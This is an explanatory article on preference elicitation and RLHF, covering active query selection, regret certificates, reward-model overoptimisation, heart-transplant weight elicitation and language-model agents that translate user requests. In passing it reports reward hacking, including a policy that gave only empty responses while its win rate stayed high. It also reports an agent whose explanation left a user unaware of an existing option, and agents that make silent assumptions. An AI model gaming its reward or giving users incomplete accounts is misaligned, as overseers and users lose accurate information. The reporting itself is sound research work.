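Developers can go through the four steps once, a few times or continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared all three schedules.

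| Schedule | Policy that generates the responses | Reward model | Policy training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All labels first (offline) | The starting policy | Fitted once to all choices | Once, after all choices |
| In rounds (periodic) | The policy from the previous round | Fitted again after each round | Restarted after each round |
| After every batch (online) | The current policy | Adjusted after every batch | Continued after every batch |

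In the experiments, a round had 25,600 choices and a batch had 64. Shorter rounds improve the result, but each round requires training the reward model and policy again. Updating after every batch avoids this because both models continue from where they were.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

Asghari and colleagues trained Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Their best method worked through the prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, the language model generated 16 responses, which form 120 pairs, and the computer chose one pair to ask about.

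To make this choice, they added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately predicts which response people would prefer. The computer picks the pair of responses for which these predictions vary most. If half the networks give the first response a 5% chance and the other half give it 95%, the variance is about 0.2. If they all give it 50%, meaning that people would be undecided, the variance is zero. The rule therefore avoids the identical options that made volume removal fail in the robot studies.

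One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Only a choice between the answers in the second pair would be very informative.

After each batch, the computer updates the reward model and then the policy. Only about one in four of the pairs used to train the policy has a label. For the others, the computer relies on the reward model, for example by pairing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Half of the training pairs come from new prompts about which the computer asks no questions.

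Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get abruptly worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. The usual signal for a response is P − 1/2, where P is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people will prefer that response, so the policy becomes more likely to give a response with P = 0.7 and less likely to give one with P = 0.3. The alternatives, going back to a version from before the decline or training more slowly, both gave worse results.

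Asghari and colleagues measured performance by the win rate, the average probability that the trained model's response would be preferred to the starting model's, on 1,000 prompts not used in training. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched offline training on 200,000. This improvement combines the effects of continuous updates and better questions, and they report that each helped a lot.

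The answers to these questions were simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. The simulator scored both responses and picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Asghari and colleagues used a larger model so that the simulated preferences would be more complex than the policy being trained, as real ones may be. But the simulated choices followed the same formula that the learned reward model assumed, and the simulator also calculated the win rates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method learns the simulator's preferences quickly, but weaker evidence about real people, who misread questions and disagree with each other.

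The article's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)⁻ᵇ

to each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves, they expect their method with one million choices to match offline training with one billion. There were only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. A small error in b would change the result enormously.

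### Does choosing the questions help?

Two other groups tested question selection in 2026, and their results are much less uniform. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters, using an online version of DPO with other AI models as judges. Their active method first picked the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. They compared this method with choosing pairs at random, using the same number of labels and 625 training steps.

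Active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge and harmless answers as the goal, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 0.664 with active selection and 0.851 with random pairs. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2B also did worse with active selection, though by less. Each cycle of choosing questions and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and nine with random pairs.

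The active method did help when training was unstable. With a safety-focused judge called Beaver, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 percentage points on general ability tests when Oh and colleagues used random pairs, but almost nothing when they used active selection. They ran each method only three times, and the large average loss came from some runs collapsing. They conclude that active selection may reduce the risk of such failures but doesn't make learning more efficient.

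Their method and Google DeepMind's measure different kinds of uncertainty. A policy can spread its probability over many possible wordings even when everybody would agree on the better response. The 100 reward networks measure uncertainty about people's choices more directly, which may explain part of the difference in results. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their result doesn't rule out others.

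*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of choosing pairs of responses. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote a response, the method being tested selected two of them, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting data to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four tests for the policy and measured on one test for the reward model.

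| Method | Which two responses it tends to select | Policy | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Two whose comparison is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that are probably good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A good response and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that is probably good and one that is probably bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
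| DeltaUCB | Two with the largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Three established methods produced worse data for the policy than random selection did. Melikidze and colleagues' two methods, in the last two rows, did much better. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000. They saved fewer labels when training reward models, where they needed about 40,000 to match training on a complete dataset collected without active selection.

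MaxMinLCB resembles the Current Solution Strategy in that it compares two strong options, which is useful for someone who has to choose between them. But a policy learns from the contrast between a better and a worse response, and that contrast is small and often unclear when both responses are good. InfoMax produces a slightly better reward model than random selection, though the difference is within the noise, and a clearly worse policy. So the most informative question about people's preferences isn't necessarily the one that most improves the system's behaviour.

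The two most successful methods in the table choose pairs with a large difference in predicted reward, which also runs against the usual theory of learning a reward model. Liu and colleagues show that, for a linear reward, the information from a comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of one of the two answers. A comparison with a 95% chance of one answer therefore gives only about a fifth as much information as an even one with the same difference in features.

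Oh and colleagues also selected pairs with large gaps, but with less success. Their candidates all came from the model they were training, while Melikidze and colleagues could choose among 30 models of very different quality, which probably gave them much larger gaps. Melikidze and colleagues also tried a method that uses no labels and always treats a large Qwen model's response as better than a small one's. It improved the policy by 0.137, more than any method in the table, but the reward model by only 0.100. It also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, whereas random selection did well with them if there was enough data.

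### What ends the questioning

In all of these experiments, researchers set the amount of training or the number of labels in advance. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed number of answers for each task and asked fewer questions per hour as training went on. Oh and colleagues stopped after 625 steps, and Melikidze and colleagues stopped when they ran out of prompts. Asghari and colleagues also used a fixed set of prompts. For offline training, they saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of test prompts, but they didn't use that win rate to decide when to stop asking questions.

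Liu and colleagues likewise describe choosing questions as a way to get the most out of a limited labelling budget. None of these studies used a regret certificate to decide when to stop RLHF, but they are research experiments, and companies may have other rules for the models they deploy.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) presents a theoretical method that comes closer to a certificate. It starts with a fixed collection of prompts, each with two responses, and assumes that the reward is linear in known features. The computer asks questions until, with high probability, it can identify the better response in every pair.

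For each pair, the computer calculates a confidence interval for the difference in reward. If the interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5, the first response is better, and the computer can stop asking about that pair even though the exact difference is still very uncertain. If the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3, the computer has to continue, even though this interval is much narrower. Methods that only try to narrow the widest interval would waste questions on the first pair. Zhao and Jun give an example with d unrelated pairs, one of which differs by only a small amount ε. The number of labels grows in proportion to d/ε² if the computer ignores where the intervals lie, and to d + 1/ε² if it doesn't. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, though the actual numbers also depend on constants and logarithmic factors.

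Like minimax regret, this rule can leave much of the preference unknown, but it handles close calls differently. Confusing two almost equally good responses causes almost no regret, so a regret rule with a reasonable tolerance wouldn't need to distinguish them. Zhao and Jun's rule uses most of its questions on such pairs, and it can't finish if two responses are exactly equal.

The guarantee also requires the computer to ask every question from its main phase twice, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on earlier answers. The computer then fits the final reward model to the second set of answers. Zhao and Jun therefore also propose a simpler method that always asks about the pair with the most unresolved uncertainty, but it stops when a labelling budget runs out. Even the full guarantee covers only the original pairs, not the responses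 that a newly trained policy might give. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Incremental preference elicitation | RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is unknown | A few preference parameters in a chosen formula | A reward function for any prompt and response, usually a neural network |
| Who answers | Usually the decision maker | Usually many paid annotators, or an AI model in their place |
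| What the options are | Feasible solutions, normally fixed during the session | Samples of behaviour, often from a policy that changes during training |
| How the computer chooses queries | By regret, information gain or the size of the admissible set | Often at random, otherwise by disagreement between reward models or predicted differences in quality |
| What ends the questioning | A regret tolerance, another calculated rule, a budget or a satisfied decision maker | In the experiments above, a fixed number of labels, prompts or training steps |
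| What is guaranteed | With a regret rule, that no available solution is better by more than the tolerance, if the formula and answers are correct | Usually nothing about the best possible policy, only a measured score |

The difference in the second row affects what the answers mean. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes all annotators share the same preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer long ones, the reward model learns the same small difference in reward as it would from a single person who chooses short answers 60% of the time. A policy trained on this reward would slightly favour short answers, which suits that person but neither group of annotators. Some newer reward models include information about the annotator, but developers then have to decide whose preferences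 the policy should follow.

A held-out score also measures something different from a regret certificate. A win rate of 80% means that the judge would usually prefer the trained model to the starting model, but it puts no upper bound on how much better another policy could be. The judge can also be wrong, and raising its score too far leads to overoptimisation. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the policy ended up giving only empty responses while its win rate was above 70%.

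Minimax regret would be very hard to calculate for a chatbot. With a neural network, the reward functions that fit the answers don't form a simple shape that linear programming can search. Finding the strongest rival is even harder, because it would require finding the best policy for each reward function that is still plausible, and each of those searches could take a full training run.

Developers could calculate a more limited version. Asghari and colleagues already have 16 responses to each prompt and 100 estimates of the reward, so they could calculate how much worse the policy's usual response is than the best of the 16 under each estimate. If the difference were small for nearly all prompts and estimates, more labels would probably not help much with choosing among those responses. This would be closer to a regret rule than a win rate is, but it would miss better responses that the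 policy never generates and errors that all 100 estimates share.

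## When is partial knowledge of a preference not enough?

A regret certificate holds only for the solutions that the computer compared when it calculated the regret. In the example with A, B and C, questioning ended with w, the weight of the first cost, between 1/3 and 0.625, and B proven to be the best choice. Suppose a fourth solution, D = (3, 7.5), becomes available. Its score is 7.5 − 4.5w, so it beats B whenever w is above 5/9, which the answers so far allow. At w = 0.625, the decision maker would lose 0.3125 by getting B instead of D.

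| If the computer recommends | Max regret before D | Max regret after D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| B | 0 | 0.3125 |
| C | 1.75 | 2.06 |
| D | – | 1 |

The new solution has raised the minimax regret from 0 to 0.3125, which new answers can never do. The computer has to start asking questions again unless the tolerance is at least 0.3125. Here it only needs to ask whether the decision maker prefers B or D. The decision maker with w = 0.45 prefers B, which lowers the upper limit on w to 5/9 and brings the regret back to zero. Someone with w = 0.6 would prefer D, and that answer would also settle the choice.

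Losing a solution can also undo the certificate. If D had never appeared and B had sold out, the computer would have had to choose between A and C, with a minimax regret of 1.75.

In both cases the earlier answers are still correct and still restrict the weights. Only the proof has expired. Reopening the session is therefore cheap if the options rarely change and the decision maker is still available. Full identification makes more sense if the options change often, or if software has to choose later without being able to ask. Suppose the estimated weights are within a distance ε of the true ones, and the software picks the solution x with the highest estimated utility. For any rival y,

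true utility of y − true utility of x ≤ ε × (distance between x and y),

where the distance is between their lists of objective values. This holds for any set of solutions, including sets that nobody has thought of yet.

### Learning weights for a changing transplant system

Zilberstein and colleagues give this as their reason for learning the weights themselves in their study of donor hearts. They also wanted to combine the preferences of many people. If each person's estimated weights are within ε of their true weights, the average of the estimates is within ε of the true average. Regret certificates can't be averaged this way when they recommend a different policy for each person.

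They also show how the two goals are related. Scale the weights so that they form a vector u of length 1, and let the options be all outcome vectors of length 1 without negative entries. The best outcome for this person is then u itself, with a utility of 1. If the computer recommends û instead, the regret is

1 − û·u = ½ × (distance between û and u)².

A regret guarantee over every conceivable outcome is equivalent to an accuracy guarantee for the weights. An error of 0.05 in the weights corresponds to a regret of 0.00125.

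The questionnaire has two phases. In the first, each question cuts the set of admissible weights through its analytic centre, much as in the polyhedral method. This works quickly at first but can stall, and nobody can predict how many questions it will take. The computer therefore switches to the second phase after 30 questions if the weights are still too uncertain.

The second phase starts from a grid of millions of possible outcomes. The computer draws a small random sample, and the person ranks it by comparing outcomes. If the person's utility is linear, this ranking also implies preferences about outcomes outside the sample. Someone who prefers P to Q, for instance, must also prefer P to anything further from P in the direction of Q. The computer removes all outcomes that can't be the favourite, including those that the first phase already excludes, and draws a new sample. In the original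 method by Cohen-Addad and colleagues, each round removes at least half of the remaining candidates on average. The outcome left at the end points in the same direction as the person's weights, to within ε.

With d objectives, the expected number of queries is at most proportional to d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), plus the 30 from the first phase. The minimum, which is proportional to d log(1/ε), comes from counting the possible answers. Each query has three, including "too close to call", so Q queries can distinguish at most 3^Q weight vectors. The number of clearly different weight vectors grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(d − 1). Ignoring constants, Q must be at least (d − 1) log₃(1/ε), which is about 14 for six objectives and an error of 0.05.

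Without the linear formula, the minimum number of questions is far higher. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we know only that people never object to an improvement, finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In the proof, each person is satisfied only by certain combinations of half the objectives, and knowing the answer for one combination doesn't help predict the others. Six objectives have 20 such combinations, and 20 objectives have 184,756. Stopping early doesn't avoid the problem, because the exponential minimum applies even to choosing the best outcome without learning all the utilities. Avoiding it requires some assumption about the formula.

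### Forty questions, and what they predicted

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the questionnaire, 14 of them with doctorates. They each answered between 17 and 74 queries, 39.8 on average. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 queries, and the researchers excluded them. Forty queries therefore seem too many for a large share of volunteers.

Each participant then answered ten random questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding those marked "too close to call". Most of the errors were close calls, and the figure rose to 93.6% when the researchers also forgave errors where the two outcomes differed by at most 0.1 in estimated utility. They also tried language models that read the participants' answers and written explanations. For the 13 participants who wrote explanations, the best model predicted 79.2% of answers,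 compared with 82.3% for the linear formula.

These results support the linear formula as a reasonable approximation, but they don't confirm that the weights are accurate to within 0.05, because that guarantee assumes correct answers. In simulations where answers could be wrong by a margin of up to 0.1 in utility, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35, or seven times the target. The two-phase method still had 30% less error under noise than attribute-wise binary search, a method by Ge and colleagues that needs about as few questions when the answers are exact.

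### What a ratio of 0.95 measures

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and used data from January to March 2019 to train an allocation policy that maximises the utility those weights define. They then simulated the US system from April to December 2019 using the real arrivals of donors and patients. They compared the policy with a greedy one, which gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and with an optimiser that had perfect foresight and so gave the best achievable result.

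| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
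| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Ratio to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The 0.95 measures how well the software maximised the elicited utility without seeing the future. It could be just as high if the weights were wrong, because the goal and the score both depend on the same weights. The greedy policy reached 0.92 without using the weights, so most of the gain over the current policy came from pursuing life years. The elicited weights mainly improved access for disadvantaged patients.

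The ratios also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility would raise the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.84 without changing anyone's preferences.

Nobody asked the participants whether they preferred the optimised policy's results to the current ones, although this would have taken only one more question showing them those two columns. Patients and transplant clinicians might weigh the objectives differently from a mostly academic sample. The life years are predictions from statistical models, so a real policy change could turn out differently even if the weights are right.

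### Training towards outputs that nobody compared

Reward models need to transfer too, since developers use them to score outputs that didn't exist when people answered the questions. The problem is worse than with solution D, which came from outside and could have been anything. RLHF training produces the new outputs itself and favours those with a high predicted reward, including any that the reward model overrates.

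Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution, and that the reward model's errors are independent of quality and just as widely spread. On average, half of the apparent advantage of outputs with a high predicted reward is then error. Choosing outputs with higher predicted rewards still improves true quality, but only by half as much as the predicted reward increases. True quality can start to fall if the errors are larger among unusual outputs, which people rarely compared.

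*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs. The original model gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flaw makes the reward model score the rare output highest. The reward model would still look reliable in ordinary tests, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs would include the rare one. If training applies a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the original model, the trained policy gives the rare output more often than the best one once the reward model scores the rare output more than 3.2τ higher.

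Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called overoptimisation, in 2022 with a set-up that later studies have adopted. A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for people, both making the comparisons and grading the final policy. A second reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on its scores. According to the summary in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the policy's distance from the original model, and later fell. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a policy that always gives the same output, it equals log(1/q), where q is the original model's probability of giving that output.

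Newer methods haven't removed the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across model sizes and training methods, including DPO. The decline can begin during the first pass through the training data.

The harm from a reward model's errors depends heavily on which outputs it gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that are wrong about different outputs. If the reward model reverses the order of the best outputs, the policy's win rate can look acceptable while the policy stays close to the original model, but it collapses as the policy moves further away. Ranking the high-quality outputs correctly is enough for effective training. This fits the logic of regret, where knowledge matters only if it could change the choice. Partial knowledge can therefore be enough for a reward model too, but it has to cover the best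 outputs, and training keeps producing new candidates for them.

### How much training the labels can support

Aouad and colleagues calculate how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the original policy is then at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

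where K is the permitted distance from the original policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The two terms have separate explanations. A policy within distance K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however much it knows about the rewards. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those.

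Beyond a distance of roughly log(pM), the labels don't support further training. Doubling the number of labels extends this distance by only about 0.7. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the maximum gain by about a fifth.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each test prompt, they picked the response with the highest learned reward from up to 8,192 candidates. The best gold reward reached this way grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

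Aouad and colleagues found the best stopping point for each reward model by checking the gold model. Developers who rely on people instead would have to pay for those checks. The formula also applies only when developers choose the pairs without any information about the rewards, as when they collect all the labels once, in advance. It doesn't cover labels on the outputs of a partly trained policy, because earlier labels have already influenced which outputs people see. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

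### Reopening the questions after each round

Asking people about the current policy's outputs tests the reward model on the new options, just as the question about D tested the weight w. One answer about D restored a complete proof, but a round of feedback on a language model takes thousands of judgements and proves nothing about the next round's outputs.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation shrinks from round to round as the reward model gets closer to the gold model. The improvements start to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remains. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach but left less room for optimisation.

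In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured what such rounds require. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each output and scoring it. The reward model was a copy of the model in training that learned to reproduce the expert's assessments. After a few hundred training steps, the expert assessed the latest model's outputs, the researchers updated the reward model, and training continued.

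They compared the results with those from training in which the expert scored every output, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The table shows how much of the improvement from scoring every output each schedule achieved.

| Task | Assessments before training | Assessments per round | Share of the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
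| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Experiment plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Experiment plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

Without any expert feedback in the reward model, training achieved 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for plans, even though the researchers used the expert to stop training before the results got worse. Fresh feedback therefore helped a lot, and it needed far fewer assessments than scoring everything. Even so, if a human expert needed ten minutes to assess a 1,000-word plan, a round of 1,500 assessments would take 250 hours.

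Ye and Benton also tried a less demanding method, changing only the reward model's instructions. For stories, this took about 3,000 assessments but achieved at most 35% of the improvement. Most of the assessments went into choosing between versions of the instructions and checking for overoptimisation. They checked every 50 training steps, using about 100 assessments each time, which they considered necessary because overoptimisation was difficult to reverse. So working out when to ask again can take more effort than collecting the new answers.

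The form of the feedback also made a difference. A reward model that learned only the expert's scores, without the written assessments, led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round. When Ye and Benton selected for assessment the outputs on which the reward model was most uncertain or disagreed most with the expert, the updated instructions were not clearly better than with random outputs. They ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert may be less consistent than a language model.

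Other remedies improve the reward model without necessarily adding labels. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models and more robust training objectives alongside repeatedly collecting preferences, and proposes its own regret-based method. But an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, so someone still has to check the output.

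### Can staying close to the original model replace new labels?

Developers might reply that the penalty for moving away from the original model already solves much of this problem. If the policy stays close, its outputs resemble those people compared, so the old labels remain relevant. According to the formula by Aouad and colleagues, the labels can in principle support the training as long as the policy's distance from the original model stays below about log(pM), so a developer who wants only a modest improvement may not need another round of comparisons.

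But the penalty also limits the gain to at most σ√(2K), so doubling the maximum gain requires four times the distance K. The distance that the labels support grows only with the logarithm of their number, so a developer who collects them all in advance would have to raise that number to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a trillion. A strict penalty avoids the need for new labels only by ruling out large improvements.

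The penalty also does little about errors on outputs that the original model already gives often. A model that learns to always give an output with an original probability of 30% moves a distance of only 1.2, compared with 6.9 for an output with an original probability of one in a thousand. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the consequences exactly in a small model, using two cases in which the largest error is the same size. The original policy has a true reward of about 0.31. When the reward model overrates rare outputs, training first raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it, so a penalty of the right strength would help. When the largest error is on a common output, the true reward falls from the start, and even a restricted form of optimisation can reduce it to about 0.04.

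People are more likely to compare common outputs, so they should catch many of these errors in the first round. They won't catch an error they share, such as a preference for answers that sound confident.

A penalty can also be combined with new labels. Asghari and colleagues' online method penalises distance from a moving average of the policy's recent versions instead of from the original model. The policy can then move as far as the feedback takes it, but only gradually, and people can judge its outputs along the way. Asghari and colleagues don't report how much the moving average contributes by itself. It limits how far the policy moves between batches of labels, so it offers little protection if training continues after the labels stop.

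## Can a machine answer in the person's place?

Fresh human judgements take time and effort to collect, so it is tempting to let a program supply them. A program can stand in for the delivery manager in three different ways. It can translate the manager's words into numbers, for example by turning "customers are waiting too long" into a penalty for each minute of delay. It can simulate a manager, so that researchers can test a method without recruiting anyone. Or it can replace the manager's judgement and choose the plan itself.

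Translation mistakes are the easiest to catch, because the manager still sees the plan and can object. A mistake in a simulation misleads researchers about how good a method is. If a program replaces the manager, a mistake may go unnoticed, since nobody asks the one person who could recognise it.

### Translating requests into parameters

In ParetoChat, one language-model agent works out whether the user wants a new solution, is commenting on an earlier one or wants a summary. Another picks a formula, such as a weighted sum, a strict order of priorities or a reference point, and fills in the numbers. The user can save the resulting solution, reject it or ask for something else until they end the session. The system does not calculate regret or information gain.

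Ceyhan gives an example with 14 feasible plans that the user can't see. The user asks for a balance between cost and speed and gets a plan that costs €9,000 and averages 36 minutes per delivery. The user then asks for about 30 minutes and gets 34 minutes for €25,000. That is too expensive, so they ask for something in between and get 35 minutes for €14,000, all without naming any weights. But in the second round, the system's explanation was that it had looked for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes, when a plan with exactly 30 minutes existed at €100,000. Ceyhan considers the system's choice sensible because the user had first asked for balance. This user would probably have rejected the €100,000 plan, but the explanation gave them no reason to suspect that it existed.

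Ceyhan, who works for Just Eat Takeaway, also tried ParetoChat on the company's past data. In one city, the task was to assign 449 orders to 284 couriers. The user asked for the smallest delivery delay, and ParetoChat used a weighted sum with 80% of the weight on delay, which gave a total of 288 minutes. When the user asked for the minimum achievable, ParetoChat returned the same plan. When the user asked again, it raised the weight to 90%, and the delay fell to 285 minutes. It put delay strictly first only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method" by name. The resulting plan was worse than the previous one, with the same delivery delay and a longer pickup delay. In another city, ParetoChat had translated almost the same request into a strict order of priorities straight away.

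The user lost only three minutes to the misreading here, but needed a technical term to correct it. Ceyhan therefore wants the formula and its numbers to stay visible. Seeing them mostly helps users who can tell a weighted sum from a priority order, and those users need the translation least. The case study also has no independent measure of whether the final plans were good.

*LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) used the language model for more of the task. The system helps people plan day trips. The model suggests sights, scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it suits the traveller, and estimates how long a visit takes. A solver then finds the best route within a time limit. Twelve people planned trips to three cities they had never visited, using versions of LAPPI for two cities and Google Maps, Google Search and ChatGPT for the other.

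All 24 LAPPI plans kept to the time limit, compared with 8 of the 12 plans made with ordinary tools. Participants found planning with LAPPI easier and more efficient, and were more confident that the plan was good. There was no significant difference in how well they thought the plan reflected their preferences (p = 0.17), but a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest one. Whether a plan would keep to the time limit in practice also depends on the model's estimates of how long people spend in a museum.

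Kuroki and colleagues also report that LAPPI's routes had higher total preference scores than routes GPT-4 planned directly. A language model had assigned those scores, so the result shows that the solver is better at maximising them, not that travellers would have preferred its routes.

### Noticing what a request leaves out

Somebody has to define the problem before ParetoChat can work on it, and people often leave out something important. For example, if someone had asked the delivery manager whether lateness had a hard limit, the computer would not have certified a plan that cost €90 too much.

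Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, test whether language models ask such questions. They call a request complete if every plausible way of filling in the missing facts leads to the same optimisation problem. This resembles stopping at zero regret but is stricter in one respect, because two different problems can have the same best plan. For example, if the best plan for tonight already brings every courier back to the depot, requiring them to return doesn't change it. Completeness is also much harder to check than zero regret. Linear programming can search all admissible weights, but nobody can list every plausible fact about a business, so the language model has to judge when it has asked enough.

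Ge and colleagues' benchmark, OR-Clarify, contains 100 optimisation tasks. They started from complete descriptions and hid about half of the facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions that a reader couldn't work out from the rest. This produced 178 hidden requirements, 158 of which they rated important. A simulated user has the hidden facts but reveals only what the agent asks about. The agent gets credit for a requirement only if it asks about it specifically before declaring itself ready to build the model. Treating an unconfirmed requirement as settled counts as a silent assumption.

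Ge and colleagues also propose InterOPT, a method in which the agent keeps a list of gaps in the request and updates it after every answer. The agent then drafts three questions about these gaps and asks the one most likely to affect the problem. The table compares InterOPT with simpler methods and with the interview stage of ORPilot, an earlier system, all using the same language model.

| Question format | Method | Sessions that found every important requirement | Silent assumptions per session | Questions per session |
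| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Plain questioning | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open | ORPilot interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Multiple choice | Plain questioning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT did best with multiple-choice questions, where the user could also write in a correction, but it asked about four times as many questions as plain questioning did. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of four language models used without any special method, found every important requirement in 58.3% of sessions in either format.

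The main weakness was in deciding when to stop. In the open format, the agent using InterOPT declared itself ready in 98.8% of sessions, and 40.6% of all sessions were judged in the evaluation to have ended too early. Nothing in the method prevents the agent from stopping while gaps remain on its own list. One test suggests that making it work through the list wouldn't be enough. A version that turned the listed gaps directly into questions asked 9.5 per session and made fewer than half as many silent assumptions, but it found every important requirement in only 50.6% of sessions, presumably because some requirements never got onto the list.

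In all of these tests, the missing facts already existed and the simulated user could state them when asked. A real manager may never have considered whether couriers' hours should count as an objective. Asking the manager is useful, but answering requires a new decision, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent could make that decision well.

### Simulating a person to test a method

Ceyhan couldn't use the courier data to test whether ParetoChat finds the plan a manager would like best, because nobody had recorded which plan that was. The test instead used an artificial decision maker, a language model with instructions for each method under test. It requests solutions, gets a score for each from a hidden value function, and keeps the best one. It never sees the function's formula, so it has to discover its assigned preferences by trying solutions. This is somewhat like a person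 who is still learning what they prefer, although no manager gets an exact score for every plan.

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and the reference point method on knapsack problems and on set partitioning, where every item must belong to exactly one chosen group. The table shows averages over 30 sessions for a linear value function. A gap of 0% means the session found the best solution, and 100% means it ended with the worst Pareto-optimal one.

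| Problem | ParetoChat: gap | Solutions seen | NIMBUS: gap | Solutions seen | Reference point: gap | Solutions seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 0.8% | 5.3 | 1.0% | 14.0 | 2.8% | 13.3 |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 4.2% | 6.1 | 6.4% | 17.8 | 1.6% | 18.1 |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 6.5% | 5.6 | 6.2% | 14.8 | 1.6% | 19.5 |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | 0.4% | 5.6 | 0.3% | 10.5 | 0.4% | 9.5 |

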